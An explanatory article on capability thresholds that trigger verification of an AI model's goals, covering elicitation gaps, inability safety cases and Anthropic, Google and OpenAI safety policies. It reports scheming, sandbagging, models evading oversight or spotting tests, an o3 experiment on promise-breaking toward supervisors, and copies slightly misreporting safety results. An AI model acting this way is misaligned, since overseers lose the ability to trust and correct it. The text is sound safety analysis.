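# Capability thresholds for verifying an AI model's goals, and how weak testing can delay them

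## Background: ability tests, goal verification and the rule that links them

Several AI developers have rules that tie safety work to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer writes down in advance, along with an action it must take once a model reaches that level. One such action is goal verification, meaning any assessment of whether a model has, or would act on, goals its developers did not intend. A model that pursues such goals, or tends to behave in ways its developers did not intend, is misaligned. The reasoning is that a model too weak to carry out a harmful plan can do little harm whatever its goals, so goal verification, which is slow and uncertain, can wait until tests show that the model is strong. If the tests miss part of what the model can do, goal verification starts late, and people may be using the model in the meantime.

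### Models, agents and the trouble with reading goals

The rules apply to frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) loosely defines these as models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the strongest existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a scaffold, turns that text into actions. The scaffold runs a command or opens a web page according to the model's output, feeds the result back, and prompts the model for the next step until the task ends. It gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Scaffolds vary widely. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, built one that offered little more than a command line, and another that generated eight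 possible actions at every step and took the one that a specially trained copy of the model rated highest.

Developers train such a model by reinforcement learning rather than writing a goal into it. An automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Different aims can produce the same output and so receive the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two older cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a system for spotting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked correct on their training data.

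The same researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a language-model version of the problem, in which a model does what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its developers want it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves identically to a well-aligned one. To tell them apart, the researchers took checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model and gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. One copy trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

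A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and the numbers describe one task, not any released product. Still, they show that good behaviour in training is compatible with at least two different aims.

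Asking the model does not help much. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an agent's claim not to object to shutdown is poor evidence of what it would do given a real chance to prevent it. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which put language models through simulated crimes and questioned them afterwards, concluded that their answers could not reliably verify how they had behaved. A model's visible reasoning is not a dependable guide either. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them, and give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a staged conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

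Researchers have not settled whether language models have goals in the ordinary sense. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour across a range of recent systems, but it leaves the question open and did not cover the newest frontier models. Goal verification can proceed without an answer, because a developer needs to know how the model would behave in situations that training did not cover. "Goal" is a convenient word for whatever explains the pattern in that behaviour.

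### What a model can do and what it would do

Shevlane and colleagues divided the testing of dangerous models into capability evaluations, which assess whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which assess whether it has the propensity to use its abilities that way. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyber-offence, deception, situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own training, testing and deployment) and long-horizon planning. For alignment, they proposed observing whether the model pursues long-term goals that no developer or user gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into collusion with other AI systems.

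The distinction has since entered regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists long-horizon planning under capabilities and misalignment with human intent under propensities. It treats both as potential sources of "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. One such risk is loss of control, defined as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code includes misalignment among its possible causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for evidence on what models can do to undermine control and, separately, on how often and why they do it.

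*VirtualCrime* provides some direct evidence that ability tests cannot replace goal verification. In its simulations, two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were almost equally competent, completing 85.2% and 84.2% of their turns without a failure. But their rates of what the study calls over-harm were 18.3% and 5.0%, respectively. A tester with only the competence figures would have judged the two about equally risky.

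The line between ability tests and goal verification is not sharp. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, acknowledges that it has no precise way to distinguish skills from propensities. It instead uses a working definition, in which a capability evaluation produces a number that sets an upper bound on how badly particular models could score, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. This definition helps explain what developers want from the test, which is a bound low enough that the model's goals would be irrelevant to that risk.

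Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluation to be harder than capability evaluation, because the tester needs assurance that the model will behave well across a wide range of settings, including ones nobody thought to simulate, and because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. This difficulty makes it attractive to test capabilities first.

### Long-horizon planning

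Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out many dependent steps towards a distant result, and correcting errors on the way. Renovating a kitchen is an everyday example. The cabinets take weeks to arrive, so the owner has to order them before any work starts. The electrician and the plumber have to finish before the plasterer comes. If the cabinets arrive in the wrong size, the owner has to reschedule the fitter, the tiler and the oven delivery. No single step is especially hard, but the owner has to keep the steps in order and repair the plan while still working towards the finished kitchen.

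Shevlane and colleagues set a somewhat higher bar. They describe a model that can plan within and across many domains, adapt to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and handle novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error. Adapting to adversaries matters for goal verification because a model with an unintended plan would have to work around people who monitor it, respond to its actions and can switch it off. A model that cannot follow a plan for more than ten minutes is unlikely to manage this. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report lists executing long-term plans and evading oversight among the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

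Testers usually measure long tasks by the time a skilled person would need. A "week-long task" therefore takes a skilled person a week, however quickly the model finishes it.

### Elicitation

One success is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the prompt, the tools or the time allowed may be at fault. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, using a better scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also train the model further on the kind of task being tested.

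The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what it could do with better elicitation. This gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that one model's accuracy on a set of general-assistant tasks varied by as much as 28 percentage points depending on which of three scaffolds it used. Testers can't observe the whole gap, because they can try harder and see how far the score rises, but they can't tell how much more a still better effort would have added.

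METR's (2024) guidelines on eliciting a model's abilities suggested sorting failures by whether an easy fix exists. A failure is "spurious" if, for example, the agent's code accidentally cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. The tester should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if, for example, the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and it counts as a failure once a good-faith effort to fix it has not worked. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

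How hard a tester should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the purpose of the test. Redwood Research distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting or retraining it, and bounding what the model itself might do if something in real use brought out dangerous behaviour that the test had not. Thresholds for goal verification need the second kind of bound, which is conceptually harder because a tester cannot compare the model's unknown behaviour with the skills of a known group of people.

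### The rule, step by step

The rule has a precursor in Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm on the assumption that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would then need very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it behaves as intended. Written out as a procedure, this becomes four steps:

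1. **Test ability.** The developer picks a measure of risk, builds a safer task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates to the risk itself. The last part often goes missing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to loss of control.
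2. **Compare the result with the threshold.** Where the line should go is a matter of judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as difficult to assess at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that mitigation should be mandatory, and adds that abilities may interact in ways that obscure when a model has crossed the line.
3. **Verify goals if the model has crossed it.** The developer can test behaviour across many settings, run experiments like the one on o3, or study the model's internal workings.
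4. **Decide on use.** The developer releases the model, restricts it, retrains it or holds it back.

Companies word their thresholds differently, and not all of them examine a model's goals after it crosses one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds the first two steps in all the published frameworks it covers. Some frameworks then prescribe a set of safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the remaining risk. The document does not cover methods for determining whether a model is aligned.

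The way testers run an ability test can determine whether anyone verifies the model's goals. Suppose the threshold for goal verification is success on 50% of week-long tasks, and the test has 40 of them. One tester gives the model a plain prompt, and it completes 12, or 30%. The model is under the threshold, so nobody examines its goals, and the decision on use goes ahead without that evidence. Another tester gives the same model better tools and lets it check its work. It completes 24 tasks, or 60%, and goal verification begins. Starace cites a similar gap in a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software-engineering test with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

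The example can be extended to give the length of the delay. Suppose that scores rise by 10 points a quarter from one model to the next, under either set-up. The tester with better tools would have seen the 50% line crossed a quarter ago, and the tester with the plain prompt will see it crossed two quarters from now. In general,

delay = elicitation gap ÷ rate of progress,

which here is 30 ÷ 10, or three quarters of a year. Faster progress shortens the delay, but the overshoot stays the same size. When the plain-prompt score finally reaches 50%, the model of that day can complete 80% of the tasks with better tools.

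A developer who knew the gap could correct for it by setting the trigger at 20% for plain-prompt tests. This leaves a safety margin between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. METR recommends such a margin in its 2024 example protocol to allow for later improvements, but it is hard to know how large to make it. The gap can also widen after the test, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools released later, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

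People disagree about whether the rule is sound. Some would verify goals only above a capability threshold. Others accept the threshold but want harder testing and an earlier trigger. One can also argue that goals should be assessed whatever the capability tests show, or that no test is enough for a strong long-term planner. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether planning tests measure the ability that matters, how much ability weak elicitation misses, whether a model could underperform on purpose, and whether models reach the thresholds before they become dangerous.

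## The case for verifying goals only above a capability threshold

A misaligned model can do serious harm only if it has a bad goal, the ability to act on that goal and an opportunity to do so. Supporters of verifying goals only above a capability threshold argue that a developer needs to rule out just one of the three, and that ability is the easiest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly divides the problem into means, motive and opportunity. METR looked at AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and judged that they plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they lacked the means to make one highly robust, so the reassuring part of its conclusion rests on the agents' limited ability.

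*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) writes the reasoning as a product of probabilities. It defines scheming as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically.

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. If there is a 1% chance that a model can scheme, the chance of harm from scheming is at most 1%, even if every model with the ability would use it and succeed. A developer therefore doesn't need to measure the middle factor, which concerns the model's goals, if either of the others is small enough. Balesni and colleagues describe both cases. "Scheming inability" makes the first factor small, and "harm inability" makes the last one small because the model lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe even when nobody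 tries to stop it.

Ruling out opportunity would also work in principle, but a developer who relies on monitoring and restrictions has to keep them working, and they offer no protection if a thief runs the model elsewhere. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard for an "inability argument", which must show that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. An argument that meets this standard doesn't depend on who is running the model.

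### Why ability comes first

A model's goals are harder to observe than whether it completed a task. Testers look for bad goals with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, such as an apparent chance for the model to copy itself to an outside server. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model with bad goals may still decline, either because it suspects a test or because it thinks the risk of getting caught is too high. It may also act on only a few of its opportunities. A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 opportunities, on average, would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots, but would still misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that no safety case could yet rest mainly on evidence about goals, because there was little agreement on how to make such an argument or whether it could be made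 at all.

Ability tests have errors too, but a tester can compensate for some of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task, because a model that fails even those has a clear safety margin. Nobody has a comparable scale for showing that a model is far from having dangerous goals.

A capability threshold also spares small developers the cost of intensive tests that would probably find nothing of consequence in a weak model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the strongest, starts with cheap benchmarks. The developer does little else as long as its model scores well below the frontier of early 2024, but has to run intensive tests once the model reaches any of the preset scores.

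The wider policy case comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, it will have protections Y in place or delay the model. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both accept this, because the second group expects the commitment to require little beyond testing. Developers also get a target to plan for, and can hire and do research before a model reaches capability X.

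In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives criteria for choosing the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. The threat must be plausible and very damaging, with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in losses or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The protections must also be hard to put in place. If they were quick and cheap, a developer could adopt them as soon as the risk looked at all plausible, without a tripwire. Karnofsky considers assurance against "rogue" AI hard to put in place because the science of detecting misaligned power-seeking is young.

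That criterion also gives a condition under which the case for waiting would collapse. If goal verification became cheap, Karnofsky's own reasoning would favour doing it on every model. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

### Why planning is the trigger

A hidden aim matters only if a model can pursue it across many steps. Balesni and colleagues break the basic skill into two parts. The model must first realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it. It must then choose whether to play along for now, evade or disempower the overseer, or change the overseer's goals, and act on that choice.

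Even a small error rate makes a long plan likely to fail. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, completes a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Error correction greatly improves these odds in ordinary work, but a model has fewer chances to correct errors in a secret plan, since one visible mistake may alert the people watching. Defenders of the threshold therefore expect a model to manage long honest tasks before equally long covert ones.

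Planning ability also affects whether a goal test can find anything. A chatbot can probably write a sensible two-year plan for running a food bank, but the plan is weak evidence of what the model would aim for if it ran one, because writing a plan never forces it to choose between the plan and something else. Those choices come up during the work, such as when the model could meet a deadline by skipping a hygiene check, or keep a password it no longer needs. A model that can't carry out weeks-long tasks rarely faces them, so any consistency in its plans may only reflect its writing style. Findings about such a model may also go out of date as its planning improves. A good planner has to notice when an approach is failing and return to the larger aim, and a model that learns to do this might start to reconsider the aims its developers gave it.

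This argument seems right about plans but too strong about goals in general. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 described earlier used a single coding task and found a large difference between two possible aims. And if goal tests become informative only when a model can carry out weeks-long plans, we would get good evidence at about the same time as the model becomes dangerous.

Models have already reached part of that range. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 describes agents completing tasks that would take people weeks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. But METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. During its evaluation, METR had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

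Karnofsky's main list of tripwires includes automated AI research, partly because such research tests whether models can handle many steps, creative work and unexpected problems. The list does not include planning itself, which he mentions as a possible addition, along with coordination and evasion of oversight. A developer who follows this approach is using research ability as a stand-in for the planning ability a model would need to pursue a hidden aim.

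### The inability argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues build the inability version from six premises, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. *A red team has identified the strategies that could lead to catastrophe.* A red team is a group that plays the attacker. The premise fails if the group misses a workable strategy.
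2. *The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that a model must be able to do if it can carry out those strategies.* For a model that survives and earns money on the internet, one suggested proxy is setting up an account on an online labour market. The premise fails if the model could reach the same end without that skill.
3. *The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.* The usual method is to train it on demonstrations by people. A success on the tasks defeats the premise.
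4. *That training reliably brings out the ability.* It may not if there are too few examples, if the training run goes wrong, or if a very advanced model resists the training. The demonstrations may also teach the wrong method. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by simulation, and that scores worse after training on solutions worked out by algebra.
5. *The model stays incapable throughout its use.* It could learn on the job. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that picks up missing steps in weapons development from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the developer has published the model, someone else could also retrain it.
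6. *The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the model and its users.* A better scaffold can defeat this premise, and so can a model that devises a plan nobody on the team thought of. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model's planning ability to make the second possibility less likely, which is another reason to watch planning in particular.

Deliberate underperformance by the model, known as sandbagging, would undermine the test results as well.

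The argument from scheming inability assumes that a model unable to scheme can't cause the harms in question. Balesni and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that someone has trained to insert flaws into code under certain conditions, which it can do without being able to come up with the plan itself. They suggest addressing this with security around the training data, evidence that the model couldn't do the damage even after such training, or safeguards that would catch it.

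Clymer and colleagues rate ability tests as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability. They doubt that the argument from inability would still hold for systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in a large economy. Such systems could probably make money and replicate on the internet. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly predicts that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will need evidence that a model *will not* do harm, rather than evidence that it can't. Supporters of the threshold can accept all this, because they think the threshold marks the point where the inability argument stops holding and the developer must verify the model's goals instead.

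Evidence of what models can do has since become harder to get. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities, so it also used trends, earlier models and information from Anthropic to make its judgement about multi-week projects. METR (2026) thought the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

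Safety arguments still depend heavily on models' limited capabilities, though no longer on those alone. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes further claims about goals and safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

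### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is capable of carrying out a dangerous plan. The test catches 70% of capable models and correctly clears 95% of incapable ones. Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 200 capable ones, the test catches 140 and misses 60. Of the 800 incapable ones, it clears 760 and wrongly flags 40. So 820 models get a negative result, and 60 of them are capable:

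P(capable, given a negative result) = 60 ÷ (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

The test lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to about 7%, which is real evidence but far from enough to show that the ability is absent.

Weaker elicitation lowers the share of capable models that the test catches. The table shows this effect with the 95% figure held fixed. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer who initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being capable.

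| Capable models the test catches | Chance the model is capable after a negative result, starting from 20% | The same, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 7.3% | 24% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 34% |
| 30% | 15.6% | 42% |

When elicitation is poor, a negative result barely changes the estimated probability that the model is capable. The last column matters more as models improve, because each new model is more likely to be capable before anyone tests it. The same test can therefore give much less reassurance today than it did two years ago. Repeating it helps only if the second attempt has different weaknesses, because two runs with the same bad scaffold will tend to miss the same models.

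A defender of the threshold can reply that 7% is the chance that the model is able to cause harm, and that the chance of harm is lower because the model would also need a bad goal and an opportunity. This is true, but the reply relies on an estimate of the model's goals, which the inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

The better reply is to use an easier test with a lower bar. Suppose it catches 98% of capable models but clears only 70% of incapable ones. It then clears 4 capable models and 560 incapable ones, and the chance that a cleared model is capable falls to 0.7%. But 240 incapable models now go on to goal verification, up from 40. How far to lower the bar depends on how bad an unnecessary examination is compared with a missed one. The Carnegie Endowment piece allows for this kind of safety margin, which it calls a "buffer", and acknowledges that tests will probably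 never fully rule a capability out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A buffer between that threshold and the point where catastrophic risk is no longer low is meant for cases like this, but it helps only if the developer notices the crossing and acts on it.

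### Harm that needs little planning

Critics can object that the argument overestimates how much planning harm requires. Balesni and colleagues observe that a short sequence of actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance if a model leaks the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that can develop biological weapons. Harm could also build up from many small acts, or come from copies of a model that each do part of the work, since a developer may run millions of copies at once.

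The reply to the first case is to give short routes to harm their own thresholds. Karnofsky proposes separate tripwires for cyber operations and for finding software vulnerabilities, so a model could trigger action without being good at long-term planning.

When copies of a model work together on a plan, someone or something has to divide it up, check the parts and recover when one of them fails. This coordination is itself long-horizon planning, and a tester can measure it by testing the group. METR's template requires developers to try whatever set-up works best, including several agents together, before they conclude that a model can't do a task. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that developers assess the parts of a system separately and then look for harm that could arise from their interaction.

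Harm from many small acts is the hardest of these cases for the threshold view. Its defenders can say that if a model is too weak to hide a pattern of such acts, people can find and correct it. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents, which he would handle by noticing and reacting to them. But copies of one model share the same dispositions, so they can cause such harm without coordinating. If each copy slightly misreports safety experiments in the same direction, the errors add up, even though no copy has planned beyond its current experiment. Reviewers might find nothing odd in any single result. A defender could answer by verifying the goals of any model that does safety research, however weak its planning, but whether to verify a model would then depend on its job as well as its ability.

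## What the companies' thresholds say and how they have changed

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, whether a model crosses one of the company's thresholds depends partly on how heavily people rely on the model and what they give it access to. Google and OpenAI define their thresholds for loss of control mostly by a model's abilities. None of the three companies uses a set score on a planning test to decide when goal verification starts. They treat test results as evidence and then make a judgement.

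### Anthropic: from junior researcher to whole research staff

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. The benchmark for autonomy was tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). This is the closest Anthropic has come to using a planning score as a trigger. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards, but not an examination of its goals.

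In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities at the original level did not require the stronger safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

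The same revision added the threshold most relevant to verifying a model's goals, which covered models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speed up scaling (the growth in computing power and efficiency behind each new generation of models). In March 2025, Anthropic split these two capabilities into separate levels and called the entry-level researcher one AI R&D-4. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them. This requirement is close to the four-step rule described earlier, except that Anthropic could base much of the case on good monitoring even if the model's goals remained uncertain.

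In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For this reason, it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic could then judge whether a model was clearly better than Opus 4.5, which is easier than judging whether it could do a junior researcher's whole job. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

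Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds that relate to a model's goals. One, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

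Suppose two companies run the same model. One uses it to draft emails, and the other lets it edit training code and analyse the results of safety tests. Only the second company's system plausibly crosses the threshold. A company can also move a model across the threshold by giving it a new role, without further training or any change in its test scores.

The threshold for automated research has two alternative conditions:

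- **Substitution.** The models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which gives a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. After one month, the gain would be about 44% at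 the doubled pace and 20% at the normal pace, which would be hard to tell apart when new models arrive irregularly. Anthropic can also act on a doubling it only expects, but the trigger then depends on a forecast.

The July revision narrowed the acceleration condition so that it is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace but AI tools kept it at its normal rate, the condition would not be met, even though the tools had doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and acknowledges that this has been difficult to define. That may be a reasonable aim, but it makes the condition a poor signal for when to verify a model's goals, because a model that doubles its developer's research output could be a capable planner whether or not chips are scarce.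 The high-stakes threshold would have to cover such a model when the acceleration condition does not.

### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements about goals are in the industry column.

For high-stakes misalignment, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The argument can be fairly simple at first and rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on some combination of restricted access, ability tests, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. So a developer can keep relying on the model's limited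 abilities for a while after the model crosses the threshold, whereas the defenders described in the previous section expect developers to stop relying on them at that point.

For automated research, the recommended argument is either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or inadvertently, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The second option again allows a developer to rely on safeguards. But Anthropic asks for much stricter evidence at this level, because AI systems might by then have produced much of the safety research and could have manipulated it.

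For high-stakes misalignment, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in periodic risk reports. For automated research, it also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry recommendations. It argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

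The earlier policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those past the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it does.
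- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does.

Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument for its safety. This is the race Anthropic is worried about, and poor goal verification could do a lot of damage in it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but the policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

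However, the new policy makes some assessment of models' goals routine. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with results from both capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports considered. At a minimum, these internal models include any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A public model therefore no longer has to reach a capability threshold before Anthropic must assess its goals, although the strength of the argument that Anthropic recommends still depends on a threshold.

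### Google: when loss of control cannot be ruled out

In February 2025, Google added to its framework two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out which steps would help achieve a goal. A model reached level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. It reached level 2 if Google could not rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

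Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) merges the exploratory work on misalignment with the rules on AI research. It keeps the wording of level 1 almost unchanged and calls it the Stealth and Situational Awareness "tracked capability level". A tracked level is where a risk could become significant, and a "critical capability level" is where it could become severe. Level 2 has no direct successor. Google now considers how well its defences work when it assesses any model that has reached the tracked level.

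The words "cannot rule out" change what a tester should conclude from a weak test. If a threshold requires that a model *can* do a junior researcher's job, failing a poor test tends to keep the model below the threshold. Under Google's wording, a tester who knows that the test is poor can't rule out the danger, and so should treat the model as having reached the level. This protection depends on the tester being honest about the test's weaknesses, because someone who takes the model's failure as proof of inability would still conclude that it is safe.

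A model at the tracked level is periodically assessed for remaining misalignment risk. The assessments may take into account its propensities, its abilities and Google's defences against it, and they must consider high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google can then accept the risk if its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would create a material risk. Goal verification is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but a developer with sufficiently strong safeguards could meet it without learning much about the model's goals. The requirement applies to external release and high-risk internal use, but not to further development.

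There are two critical levels above this one. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" once Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. At either level, Google has to add a safety case, which may use information about the model's propensities.

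Google's evidence comes mainly from "early warning evaluations", supplemented by expert judgement and outside information. It sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels. It commits to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It sets no equally definite deadline for assessing models it uses internally, even though it recognises that misalignment can cause harm during internal use.

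### OpenAI: from ability levels to checks at each stage of use

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says that a model with "High" capability in a tracked category can't be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. One of the tracked categories is AI self-improvement. A model is High in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

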